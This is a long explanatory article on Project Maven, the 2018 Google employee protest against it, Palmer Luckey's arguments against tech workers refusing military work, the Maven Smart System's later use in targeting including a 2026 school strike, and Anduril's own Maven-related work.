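# Palmer Luckey's criticism of the Google employees who opposed Project Maven

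## Project Maven and why Google employees opposed it

Project Maven is a programme that the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to bring commercial artificial intelligence (AI) into military use. Its first task was recognising objects in drone video, and Google was among the companies that worked on it. After Google's employees found out in early 2018, thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided to let the contract lapse. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, criticised the decision in an op-ed and other public remarks. He also criticised technology workers in general who refuse military work. Anduril was starting its own Maven work at the time.

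Luckey founded Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets for video games, in 2012, when he was 19. Facebook bought it two years later for about $2 billion. He left Facebook in March 2017, six months after news reports that he had given money to a group campaigning online for Donald Trump. Luckey says Facebook fired him over his politics, which Facebook denies. Later in 2017 he and four others founded Anduril, a defence company, to sell surveillance equipment, drones and the software that connects them.

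### From drone video to a count of objects

Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work created Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, with a memo in April 2017. The undersecretary of defense for intelligence oversaw it, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led the team. Gregory Allen (2017), a researcher on military AI, counted six founding members, none of them an expert in AI or even in computer science.

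The military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. The footage came from small ScanEagle drones and from the larger Gray Eagle and Reaper, and a single aircraft produced many terabytes a day. A team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output, and nobody ever looked at most of the data. Much of the work was dull. Analysts watched screens, counted cars or people, and typed the counts into a spreadsheet or a slide.

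Maven's software took over the initial review of footage from analysts. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team used these to train neural networks, programs that learn to recognise a kind of object from many examples. The software then picked out objects in new footage and sorted them into classes, and an analyst reviewed the results. Cukor said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that there were 38 classes, and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". By early December 2017, analysts were using the first version on real missions against Islamic State. Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million.

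The Pentagon had picked counting cars partly because the task was far removed from killing anyone. Outside experts had advised it to begin where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little damage. But after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the same footage to see who had planted the bomb and where those people went. Allen, who admired the project, pointed out that drone surveillance can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and so whether the military may lawfully attack that person. He published this two months before word of the contract spread inside Google.

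### What Google sold

Google signed its 18-month contract in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal. The terms allowed no press release without both sides' consent. Conger and Cameron broke the story in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published by the technology site Gizmodo in March 2018. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help detect objects in unclassified images.

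That was true but incomplete. According to an internal timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google engineers worked continually with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. A Google team also visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the product. Although anyone could download TensorFlow, the Pentagon was paying for the engineering.

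Google staff gave different figures for the contract's value. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that it was worth "only" $9 million. In an email from September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the total at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black wrote that spending would reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but the sentence can be read at least as naturally as a forecast of the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven. Google's executives were also interested in a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years, which Black called "directly related" to Maven.

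### The protest and Google's retreat

Word of the contract spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and Gizmodo reported it within days. Employees then wrote an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The letter had about 3,100 signatures when the New York Times published it in early April. By mid-May it had nearly 4,000, and about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 90 academics published a letter of support that also called for a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

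On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as people at the meeting told the reporters of Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Google published its AI Principles, in which Google named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

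- technology that causes or is likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
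- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

None of this was a ban on military work. On the same page Google promised to go on working with governments and the military in many other areas, and gave cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as examples. The employees had asked for a good deal more, namely a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". It is not even obvious that the Principles excluded Maven. A tool that labels objects in video is not a weapon, and whether its principal purpose is to facilitate injury was the very thing in dispute. (Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.)

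Google's break with Maven was also incomplete. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service.

### The case the employees made

Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the employees' letter, which begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Much of their argument was specific to Google. They wrote that the company reaches directly into the lives of billions of users and would lose those users' trust by joining the ranks of Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not change their view. They also expected the contract to make it harder for Google to recruit.

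These are partly business arguments, and someone who thinks well of the US military could accept them all and still want Google to stay. The signatories' point about what happens after delivery is harder to answer. Greene had assured them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and would not "be used to launch weapons". They replied that she had ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military, as the customer, had the software, it could easily use it for those tasks, whatever Google had intended. They concluded, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

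The fear of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, rests on the same reasoning. Such a weapon has to recognise a target before attacking it, and Maven's purpose was recognition. Some of the employees who spoke to Gizmodo said that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for such sensitive and potentially lethal work.

Employees also wanted a say in the company's decisions. Google had long encouraged its staff to challenge product decisions, and in 2015 employees and users got it to reverse a ban on sexually explicit blogs. The people who resigned over Maven told Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial business and less interested in objections. One said that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract", which is a smaller demand than a veto over the company's customers.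 Employees had learned of the project about five months after Google signed the contract. Managers then promised that an ethics policy would be ready within weeks, but it had still not appeared in May.

Google said in its defence that the software flagged images for a person to review and was not itself a weapon. The company said the software was for "non-offensive uses only" and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. Google also pointed out that the code was open source, so the Pentagon could use it with or without Google's help. That argument is weaker than it seems, because Google was doing so much engineering on top of the free code. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told staff that the world would be better off if militaries worked with Google as well as with traditional contractors. Aaron Pressman of Fortune dismissed this as a rationalisation for almost anything.

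Cukor made a better argument to another contractor, Clarifai, a New York start-up whose own staff were uneasy. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who published a book on Maven in 2026, recounts how he won over the company's leaders. He and his allies told them that American forces regularly make errors in war, often because they lack good information, and that software which improved the information would mean fewer people killed by mistake. If that is right, refusing to help also leads to some of those deaths. But that depends on how well the software works and what commanders do with it, and in 2018 nobody outside the programme could judge either.

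### What Maven became

The employees who expected video analysis to lead to targeting had guessed the intentions of Maven's chief, Cukor, rather well. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, Manson says that beyond object recognition, Cukor wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Google was meant to build this map, "a kind of Google Earth for war", though the idea was controversial within Cukor's own team. This doesn't show that Google's managers understood the plan. When Google declined to renew its contract, Cukor called Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military, and pitched the same idea.

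Project Maven resulted in the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, recognition software finds possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around each. In the same program, the user selects a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the effects. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the system matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Video is now one of many inputs, and by 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding the system from 179 sources.

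That command used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Manson attributes the number only partly to AI, which helped sift the data, propose targets and match them with weapons.

The signatories were therefore right about the programme's role in targeting. Nobody can say whether they were right about Google's own code, because Google left and others built the rest, including Microsoft and Amazon, which supplied some of the recognition software. Google's departure did not stop the project or visibly slow it.

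The record on autonomous weapons is more mixed. Manson reports that the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms to run on board drones and trained them to spot Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort partly failed because they arrived late and were difficult to fit to many kinds of drone. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target. Manson reads the policy as looser. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which she takes to imply supervision more than a decision on each strike.

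The worst known failure of the Iran campaign came on its first day, when American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The error began in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, which still showed a military site. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base, but a fence had separated the two by about 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main one. No object detector caused these errors, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources in March who said people were at fault.

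The software also played a part, according to later reporting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven took in the outdated record and listed the school among the sites it recommended for attack. Some staff trusted those recommendations too much, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site beforehand. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data, but it has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That source is a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes well beyond the Bloomberg findings it draws on. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry as of late October 2026.

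If these accounts are accurate, the safeguard Google pointed to in 2018, a person reviewing what the software flags, was in place at Minab. But the reviewers had minutes for lists that took hours in earlier wars.

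## Luckey's case against Google and tech workers who refuse military work

Luckey responded to Google's employees in a Washington Post op-ed, "Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military", published on 8 August 2018, two months after the company announced its withdrawal from Project Maven. He wrote it with Trae Stephens, Anduril's chairman, who also worked at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. On his own website, Luckey wrote that getting smart about national security would often mean "picking sides", and asked readers which side they would choose.

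The op-ed was more conciliatory. The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* quotes a passage in which Luckey and Stephens granted that tech workers "want to build things used to help, not harm" and wrote that they felt the same way. But they argued that shunning the military could have the opposite effect, and that companies that wanted peace "should stand with, not against, the United States’ defense community". They did not mention that Anduril was beginning its own work on Maven.

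The op-ed accepted the protesters' goal but disputed that their refusal would serve it. Over the next eight years, Luckey developed that argument and added less friendly ones about how few the objectors were, what their employers wanted from China, and where tech workers come from.

### Leading in AI and setting its rules

In November 2018, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Luckey said that "Technological superiority is a prerequisite for ethical superiority." He assumed that somebody would build AI for war, since China and Russia were already investing in it. He also had no faith in treaties, saying that a "digital Geneva Convention" would not stop China from watching its citizens and probably would not stop Russia from building weapons that fire without any human involvement. On this view, the best a democracy can do is develop military AI first and set the terms for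 its use.

He explained the urgency in Defense & Aerospace Report's *Anduril's Luckey on His New Company, Defense Innovation* (2018), an interview at a defence forum in California. He said AI improves with training data, which China could gather by surveilling more than a billion people, something the United States would not do to its own citizens. America therefore had to make use of its armed forces, he argued, which, unlike China's, can take part in several large conflicts at once.

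In July 2019, Luckey told CNBC that Google had made a mistake in letting the Maven contract expire. He compared Google's decision to a hypothetical refusal by American scientists to work on nuclear weapons on ethical grounds. If they had refused, he argued, the Nazis or the Russians might have been first, and the world would be "a lot worse". "If we had not been the leader, we would not have dictated the rules," he said of the bomb, according to *Oculus founder* (2019).

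Acquisition Talk's *Palmer Luckey talks defense industry and China* (2019) quotes Luckey as saying that the traditional contractors were very good at fighter jets and submarines but "not good at artificial intelligence, or computer vision, or sensor fusion". The people who were good at those things, he said, worked for the big technology companies. If so, the traditional contractors could not easily take over work that Google refuses, and its refusal hurts the military more than its small share of one contract would suggest.

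But other companies did do the work, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that the break with Google set back the Pentagon's development of military AI. Some delay is likely, since Cukor had to find a new builder, but that is far from changing which country leads. Engineers also changed employers. In a 2018 paper for the government, Anduril boasted of having hired engineers from Google, SpaceX and Tesla.

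Luckey has also given other reasons for the military's outdated technology. In 2018 he blamed cost-plus contracts, which reward slow and expensive work because the Pentagon pays a contractor's expenses plus a set margin. In July 2022 he told a Fortune conference that a John Deere tractor had better technology than American defence equipment, according to Meyer and Murray's *Why Anduril’s Palmer Luckey thinks Google and Apple refuse to work with...* (2022). He blamed the big contractors and the start-ups as well as the companies that had refused military work. If he is right, the engineers' protests explain only part of the problem.

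Google was replaceable, which is a problem for the protesters too. If other companies take over the work, a refusal does little damage to American power, but it also does little to keep AI out of drone warfare. This doesn't undermine the narrower claim in the employees' letter, that *Google* should not be in this business. Luckey's argument from consequences doesn't really answer that claim either, because a person can decline to do something without expecting to prevent it.

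The nuclear comparison has the same gap. Few people would dispute that a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. But in Luckey's scenario, scientists and researchers across the whole country refuse, whereas in 2018 one company declined to renew one contract. A closer parallel is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American bomb project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own, and whose departure did not stop the United States from building the bomb first.

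It is also doubtful how much the United States dictated the rules for nuclear weapons as the leader. Its monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and it negotiated the main treaty against their spread with the Soviet Union. This makes nuclear weapons an odd precedent for Luckey to cite, since he expects nothing from treaties. Software also spreads far more easily than enriched uranium, and researchers in China and Russia could use TensorFlow too.

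The Carnegie Council raises a different objection in its introduction to a podcast with Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London. It argues that technology executives justify the race for military AI as a defence of democracy, but the industry they are creating relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons. Luckey's remark about training data comes fairly close to that, though he was talking about using the conflicts America was already in and did not call for new ones.

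The protesters' hardest point to answer was that Google could not control what the military did with the software after delivery. Luckey's answer was to trust the United States, which he said had "a really strong record of protecting human rights". He added that "the biggest threats are not going to be Western democracies abusing these technologies". At the California forum he also said the country needed to set norms for the ethical use of autonomous systems, so The Intercept overstated his view when it took him to mean that America should be free to use AI without any ethical constraints. He thought the government should set those norms. Angelo (2026) reported that by 2026 he was arguing outright that the government, not the companies, should decide how the military uses AI.

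An engineer who shares Luckey's confidence in the American military has little reason to refuse military work. If an engineer lacks that confidence, the claim that China is worse is a reason to accept the work only if the choice is between the two countries.

### A "vocal minority" and a "scapegoat"

Luckey called the engineers who objected to military work a "vocal minority" who empowered America's adversaries. At Web Summit in December 2020, he blamed the companies instead, saying they had financial and public-relations reasons to avoid military work and were "happy to use these employees as a scapegoat". According to BBC's *Web Summit*, he added that the scapegoating fed the idea that tech workers were universally opposed to military work.

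"Minority" is accurate for the number of Google employees who signed the letter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than 80,000 employees in 2018, so the nearly 4,000 signatories were about one in twenty. But that share is little evidence of what the rest thought, since they may have agreed, disagreed or never read the letter.

Surveys of the wider industry are only somewhat more informative. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in the spring of 2020, and 160 replied. Asked in general about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and just under a quarter felt negative. This partly supports Luckey, because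 outright objectors were a minority, although enthusiasts were too.

The survey also contained an experiment, whose results support Luckey's case less well. Each participant read about one of five possible contracts and said how willing they would be to work on it. Of those who read about using AI to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those who read about using AI in augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Participants in the battlefield groups most often said they would avoid working on the project if their employer bid for it. At the time, Anduril was developing something quite similar to the headsets, a virtual view of the front line for soldiers.

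Only nineteen people read the description of the American battlefield project, so 42% means eight of them. The response rate was given as 4%, but CSET later put it at 1.4% and the sample at 164. People who ignore an email about Pentagon work may well view that work differently from people who answer. Aiken and colleagues call their results a first step and not definitive.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. It received 1,178 responses from software engineers, a response rate of only 1.1%. Two Pentagon offices paid for the survey, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and many also worried about AI that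 recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a person, which is much closer to what Maven became.

According to ExecutiveGov, RAND also found that at least a third of the engineers at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet nearly 90% of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. Most of the uneasy engineers were therefore probably objecting to particular uses of AI, as the Maven protesters mostly were, rather than to military force in general.

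Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and opinion may well have moved since. In July 2022, Luckey said that acquaintances who had thought him evil were getting in touch to admit they had been wrong, though this is an anecdote from an interested party.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, explained the unease to Fortune (2026) by saying that people who work on a general-purpose technology did not expect to find themselves working for a defence contractor. Her explanation doesn't depend on how many people share the unease. Anduril's engineers did expect to work for a defence contractor, so the difference between the two companies may have as much to do with who applied to each as with anyone's patriotism.

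Luckey's two descriptions of the protesters are also hard to reconcile. If they forced Google out of Maven, he can blame them for the result. If their employers only used them as cover, they changed very little, and the op-ed addressed the wrong people. A small group could deserve some blame for giving managers a convenient excuse, but Maven is a poor example because Google was not looking for an excuse to stay out. It had signed the contract willingly, its executives spent months defending it, and they were hoping for a far larger Pentagon cloud contract.

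### The Chinese market

Luckey thought tech companies used ethics as a pretext for refusing military work and that their real reason was China. In the 2018 interview in California, after a joke about Google and Maven ("China good, Pentagon bad") and a question about transnational companies, he said that a corporation which makes money in China, or wants to, may have "hundreds of billions of reasons to not prioritize the United States military". In 2020 he said that technology companies' market values were "wound up with China", though he allowed that people could disagree about how dominant a factor this was. In July 2022 he dropped that qualification, named Google and Apple, and said of the ideological explanation, "I think that's a smoke screen."

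There was some evidence for Luckey's complaint. Fox News noted that Google had an AI laboratory in China, and senior defence officials criticised the company for continuing its work there while leaving Maven. Google's 2019 denial that it worked with the Chinese military answered Thiel, who had called the company treasonous, but it did not address Luckey's complaint, which was about money. Google had also been planning a censored search engine for China, known as Dragonfly. Its managers evidently wanted to return to that market in 2018, which fits Luckey's words "or wants to".

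The evidence that this drove the decision on Maven is much thinner. China blocked many of Google's services, so the company had less to lose there than Apple, which made most of its products in the country. The timing is wrong as well. Google would have known that Beijing might object when it signed in September 2017, and it changed course only after its own staff found out. (The contract's secrecy doesn't settle anything, because a company afraid of Beijing and a company afraid of its employees would both have kept quiet.)

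Hundreds of employees also protested against Dragonfly, and Google dropped it in 2019. Their protest counts against the claim that Google's workers object to helping the Pentagon but not to helping China. The outcome also shows that employees could make Google give up a project its managers wanted in China, which makes it more plausible that they did the same with Maven.

Neither business in China nor employee protest is enough by itself to keep a company out of defence work. Like Google, Microsoft had long done business in China, and some of its employees demanded that it drop its bid for the Pentagon's cloud contract. Microsoft bid anyway and won in October 2019. Luckey has acknowledged that Microsoft works with the military.

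Matt Sheehan, who studied China's technology industry at the think tank MacroPolo, gave the BBC an account that fits these cases better. He said executives had for years courted Chinese leaders for market access and the American military for contracts, and saw no conflict between the two. But the companies had since grown so large that something like civil society had formed inside them, with the power to make executives change course. Luckey may still be right that China was "a factor", but nothing shows that it was the main one for Google and Maven.

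### Where tech workers come from

Luckey raised the question of nationality in an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded on 7 May 2026. The interviewer, Peter Robinson, described a class of Americans with no use for their own country. He brought up the Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 and more than 600 others who had just signed a new letter about the Pentagon, and asked Luckey why he was such a patriot.

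Luckey answered by talking about Facebook, where he remembered a pirate flag, a gay pride flag and a world peace flag on campus, but no American flag. "By the way, half the people at Facebook weren’t born in America," he said. He added that there was nothing bad about being an immigrant, but that a workplace where "most of the people" had not grown up with the country's values would inevitably care more about things outside the country. He gave no source for the figure, and he changed "half" to "most" from one sentence to the next. He had also left Facebook a year before the Maven protest. He did not say that the Google protesters were foreigners, but a listener could easily have concluded that they were.

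Some of the Google employees who opposed Project Maven certainly were foreign. Nolan, for example, worked for Google in Ireland. But Sergey Brin, who defended the contract to Google's staff, was born in Moscow, and Sundar Pichai, whose company signed it, was born in India. Among the respondents to the CSET survey who reported their citizenship, 81% were American citizens. That doesn't refute Luckey, since many citizens were born abroad, but it makes being foreign an unlikely explanation for the reluctance about battlefield projects.

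Americans in general have similar reservations. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 US adults, 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% supported researching them without deploying them, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

Luckey's observation can also support the employees who opposed Project Maven. If much of Google's staff and most of its users are not American, those non-Americans have no special duty to the Pentagon, and the employees' worry about losing the trust of billions of users becomes more reasonable.

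### Machines and lethal decisions

Luckey once took a position on lethal AI similar to that of the Google employees who had wanted people, not algorithms, to be responsible for lethal work. "You can’t court-martial a machine," he said at the Web Summit in 2020. "You can’t imprison a computer for war crimes." He said AI should sort through large amounts of information but should not make lethal decisions unless a person was "very explicitly looking at the data and making the call". He called this "a pretty good line to draw".

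He had been less strict two years earlier. In the California interview he said that if a person could not make every decision, a human must at least be responsible for every decision a machine made. A commander could meet that requirement by taking responsibility for a weapon that picks its own targets, without looking at any of them beforehand.

His later statements are closer to the weaker version, or go beyond it. In October 2024 he criticised limits on military AI in a talk at Pepperdine University, according to Business Insider's *Anduril's Palmer Luckey slammed restrictions on AI use in the military* (2024). At a TED event in April 2025 he called refusing to use AI in weapons an abdication of responsibility, as Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reported. On Fox News Sunday he argued that life-and-death decisions are too morally fraught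 "to not apply the best technology available to you". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* quotes him saying in the same interview that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it lets you say, "We never let a robot decide who lives and who dies."

In 2020 he had recommended roughly that rule, but he now judges a weapon by its results. If a machine kills fewer of the wrong people than a soldier would, insisting on the soldier means more of them die. This is a serious argument, and Cukor made a similar one for Maven itself. But it depends on the machine actually being better, and it leaves open whom to court-martial when the machine makes a mistake.

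In the Hoover interview, Luckey said he would bet his life that software could tell a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat by its heat, outline, radio emissions and wake. But according to Manson, Maven's own algorithms recognised a destroyer only some of the time when running on drones. Anduril's software may be much better, and it may have more kinds of sensor data to work with.

He also said that engineers can build AI that responds the same way every time. But such a program can still make the same mistake every time, and two of them built by opposing sides can interact in ways that neither side foresaw. Henry Kissinger worried about such interactions, and Robinson had raised his concern with Luckey. Luckey told the audience not to take his word for any of this, as he was "the guy making billions of dollars", and to ask the Air Force unit already flying Anduril's autonomous fighter. That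 unit is also his customer, though it has more to lose than he does if the software fails.

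## Anduril's own work on Project Maven

In March 2019, seven months after Luckey's op-ed, The Intercept reported, citing documents it had viewed, that Anduril had begun work on Project Maven in 2018. The company was also supporting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a new Pentagon office for spreading AI through the armed forces. Anduril was using Lattice, its software for merging data from many sensors, to develop a virtual-reality view of the front line for soldiers. It had completed a first phase of research, and there were initial plans to use the system in Afghanistan.

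Neither Anduril nor the Pentagon responded to The Intercept's requests for comment. Luckey had told the Web Summit in November 2018 that Anduril had equipment at several military bases, along the US border and "around some other infrastructure I can’t talk about". The Intercept took this as a hint about Maven, but it could just as easily refer to another government site.

### How Lattice was meant to work

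In 2018, Anduril mounted Lattice's sensors on the ground and on small helicopter drones that flew themselves. A hill can hide a truck from a single camera, and one flat picture is a poor guide to how far away the truck is. Lattice therefore combines readings from many sensors, a technique known as sensor fusion. If a thermal camera on the ground and a drone overhead both detect something warm moving at the same speed in the same place, the software can treat it as one object and place it in a 3D model of the terrain.

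The software also has to identify the object and follow it as it moves. An entry on SBIR, the US government's site for small-business research awards, describes Lattice as using computer vision to detect and track objects around the clock and to raise alerts. The entry is for a $50,000 Air Force award to find out whether Lattice could spot incoming cruise missiles.

In Lisbon, Luckey said that the software then labels everything in the model, runs "predictive analytics" on it, picks out what is relevant and sends that to people in the field. He did not say what the analytics would predict. In the version The Intercept describes, soldiers would see the result as a virtual scene in which they could identify potential targets and direct unmanned vehicles into combat. Luckey expected these soldiers to have "perfect omniscience over their area of operations". He thought they were unlikely to carry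 weapons and would instead operate them from far away.

Lattice had already worked in an easier setting. In a ten-week trial on a stretch of the Rio Grande Valley, it reportedly helped border authorities find and catch 55 people. The border was easier because the system only had to detect people there. A soldier in Afghanistan would also have needed to know whether a person was a fighter or a farmer, and the trial is no evidence that Lattice could distinguish between them.

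Anduril's work on Maven was different from Google's video analysis and closer to combat. If The Intercept's account is right, the Google employees who feared that Maven would go beyond labelling video had good reason to, because such work began the same year.

### What is known about the contract

Almost everything known about Anduril's 2018 work comes from that one article. The Intercept did not say what kind of documents it had viewed. The line under its headline describes Luckey as "deploying" headsets for "real battles", which goes well beyond the finished research phase and initial plans that the article reports. The article also leaves it unclear whether Maven, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or both paid for the virtual-reality research.

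Neither the reporting nor the available records give the contract's value, length or result. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists five awards that Maven made through the Army between September 2018 and February 2020. Three were contracts with ECS Federal, the intermediary that had hired Google, one was a contract with MORSE Corporation, and one was a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Anduril is not on the list, but the list leaves out subcontractors, awards through other offices, and anything before September 2018, and Anduril may have started work before then.

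Anduril could have worked under ECS, as Google did. A summary on LittleSis, a database of ties between companies and officials, names Clarifai, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Palantir and Rebellion Defense in connection with ECS's Maven contracts. It doesn't name Anduril, though its list ends in "etc."

The Pentagon has also removed public records of about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS, according to Jack Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. A defence official cited two provisions to justify the removal, one of which covers national security, but would not say how either applied. Poulson adds that the government's main spending website leaves out "other transactions", flexible agreements that the Pentagon uses to avoid its ordinary purchasing rules. A small contract with a start-up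 could therefore easily go unnoticed.

Manson's book is the fullest history of the programme. In a long review of it, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) points out that Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has for years been exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Kraus names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir among the companies that worked on Maven, but not Anduril. This is weak evidence that Anduril wasn't central, since a review leaves out most of a book.

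Luckey told Mathews (2024), in *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back, revolutionizing warfare*, that a headset running Lattice was one of the ideas in Anduril's first pitch to investors in 2017. The investors thought it would lead to a contest with Facebook and urged him to work on whatever mattered most to the country, and he turned to surveillance towers and drones instead. In 2024 he still said he wanted to work on a headset next. The Maven research was therefore probably small, or ended early, and there is no sign that soldiers in Afghanistan ever used the system.

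### Who took over Google's part

Fox News reported that Anduril had won a Pentagon contract "that Google walked away from". This is a natural mistake, and other coverage made it easier to make. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* acknowledged that there were no specifics about Anduril's contract, but described Maven as software that detects people in drone video.

Anduril began its work in 2018 and Google's contract ran until March 2019, so the dates do not fit a handover from Google to Anduril. Kent Walker's email about the handover did not name the company taking over, but according to The Intercept he told staff that Google's internal ethics review had approved it.

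According to Kraus's review, the Maven team went on using Google's algorithms, and another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Kraus doesn't name the company, but the description fits Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up that Apple bought that January. It cannot have been Anduril, because Apple has never owned Anduril.

Other accounts name different successors to Google. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in. Fortune wrote in 2023 that Palantir had replaced Google, and CSIS describes Palantir as Maven's primary industry partner ever since. In 2019, The Next Web cited a Business Insider report that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video under the internal name "Tron".

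These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maven always relied on several suppliers. ECS, which says it has been Maven's "prime integrator" since the beginning, claims to have fielded hundreds of algorithms. Palantir built the platform people used to view the results, and other suppliers provided recognition software for it.

If Anduril's research overlapped with anything Google was meant to do, the overlap was with the digital battlefield map that Cukor had wanted, which is fairly similar to a soldier's virtual view of the front. According to Kraus, Cukor began working on a display platform in 2018 with a few organisations, including Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, and Palantir's prototype largely won out. Anduril could have been one of the others, but nobody has reported that it was.

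### Later links between Lattice and Maven

A documented link came six years later, in December 2024, when Anduril and Palantir announced that they were connecting Lattice to the Maven Smart System. They wrote that the military was losing most of the data from its sensors, vehicles and weapons, which could have been used to train AI. Under their plan, Lattice would collect this data in the field and send it to secure government storage. Palantir's software would label the data and help developers train AI models on it. The military could then use the models through its existing systems, including Lattice and the Maven Smart System.

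Palantir and Anduril wrote that their combined platform was already in use under government contracts, but did not name the contracts. DefenseScoop's *Palantir, Anduril form new alliance to merge AI capabilities for defense customers* (2024) reported the partnership largely in the companies' own words, and added that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had awarded Anduril $100 million that week. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the three-year contract was to expand Lattice Mesh, a network that gives front-line forces data from more than a hundred types of sensor. The office had absorbed most of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Anduril was supporting in 2018.

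The two companies' systems have since become more closely tied. In June 2026, the U.S. Army put Anduril in charge of the shared data layer for a new command system, which pairs Lattice with Palantir's Foundry software (*Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). But none of this shows that the 2018 research contributed to the Maven Smart System.

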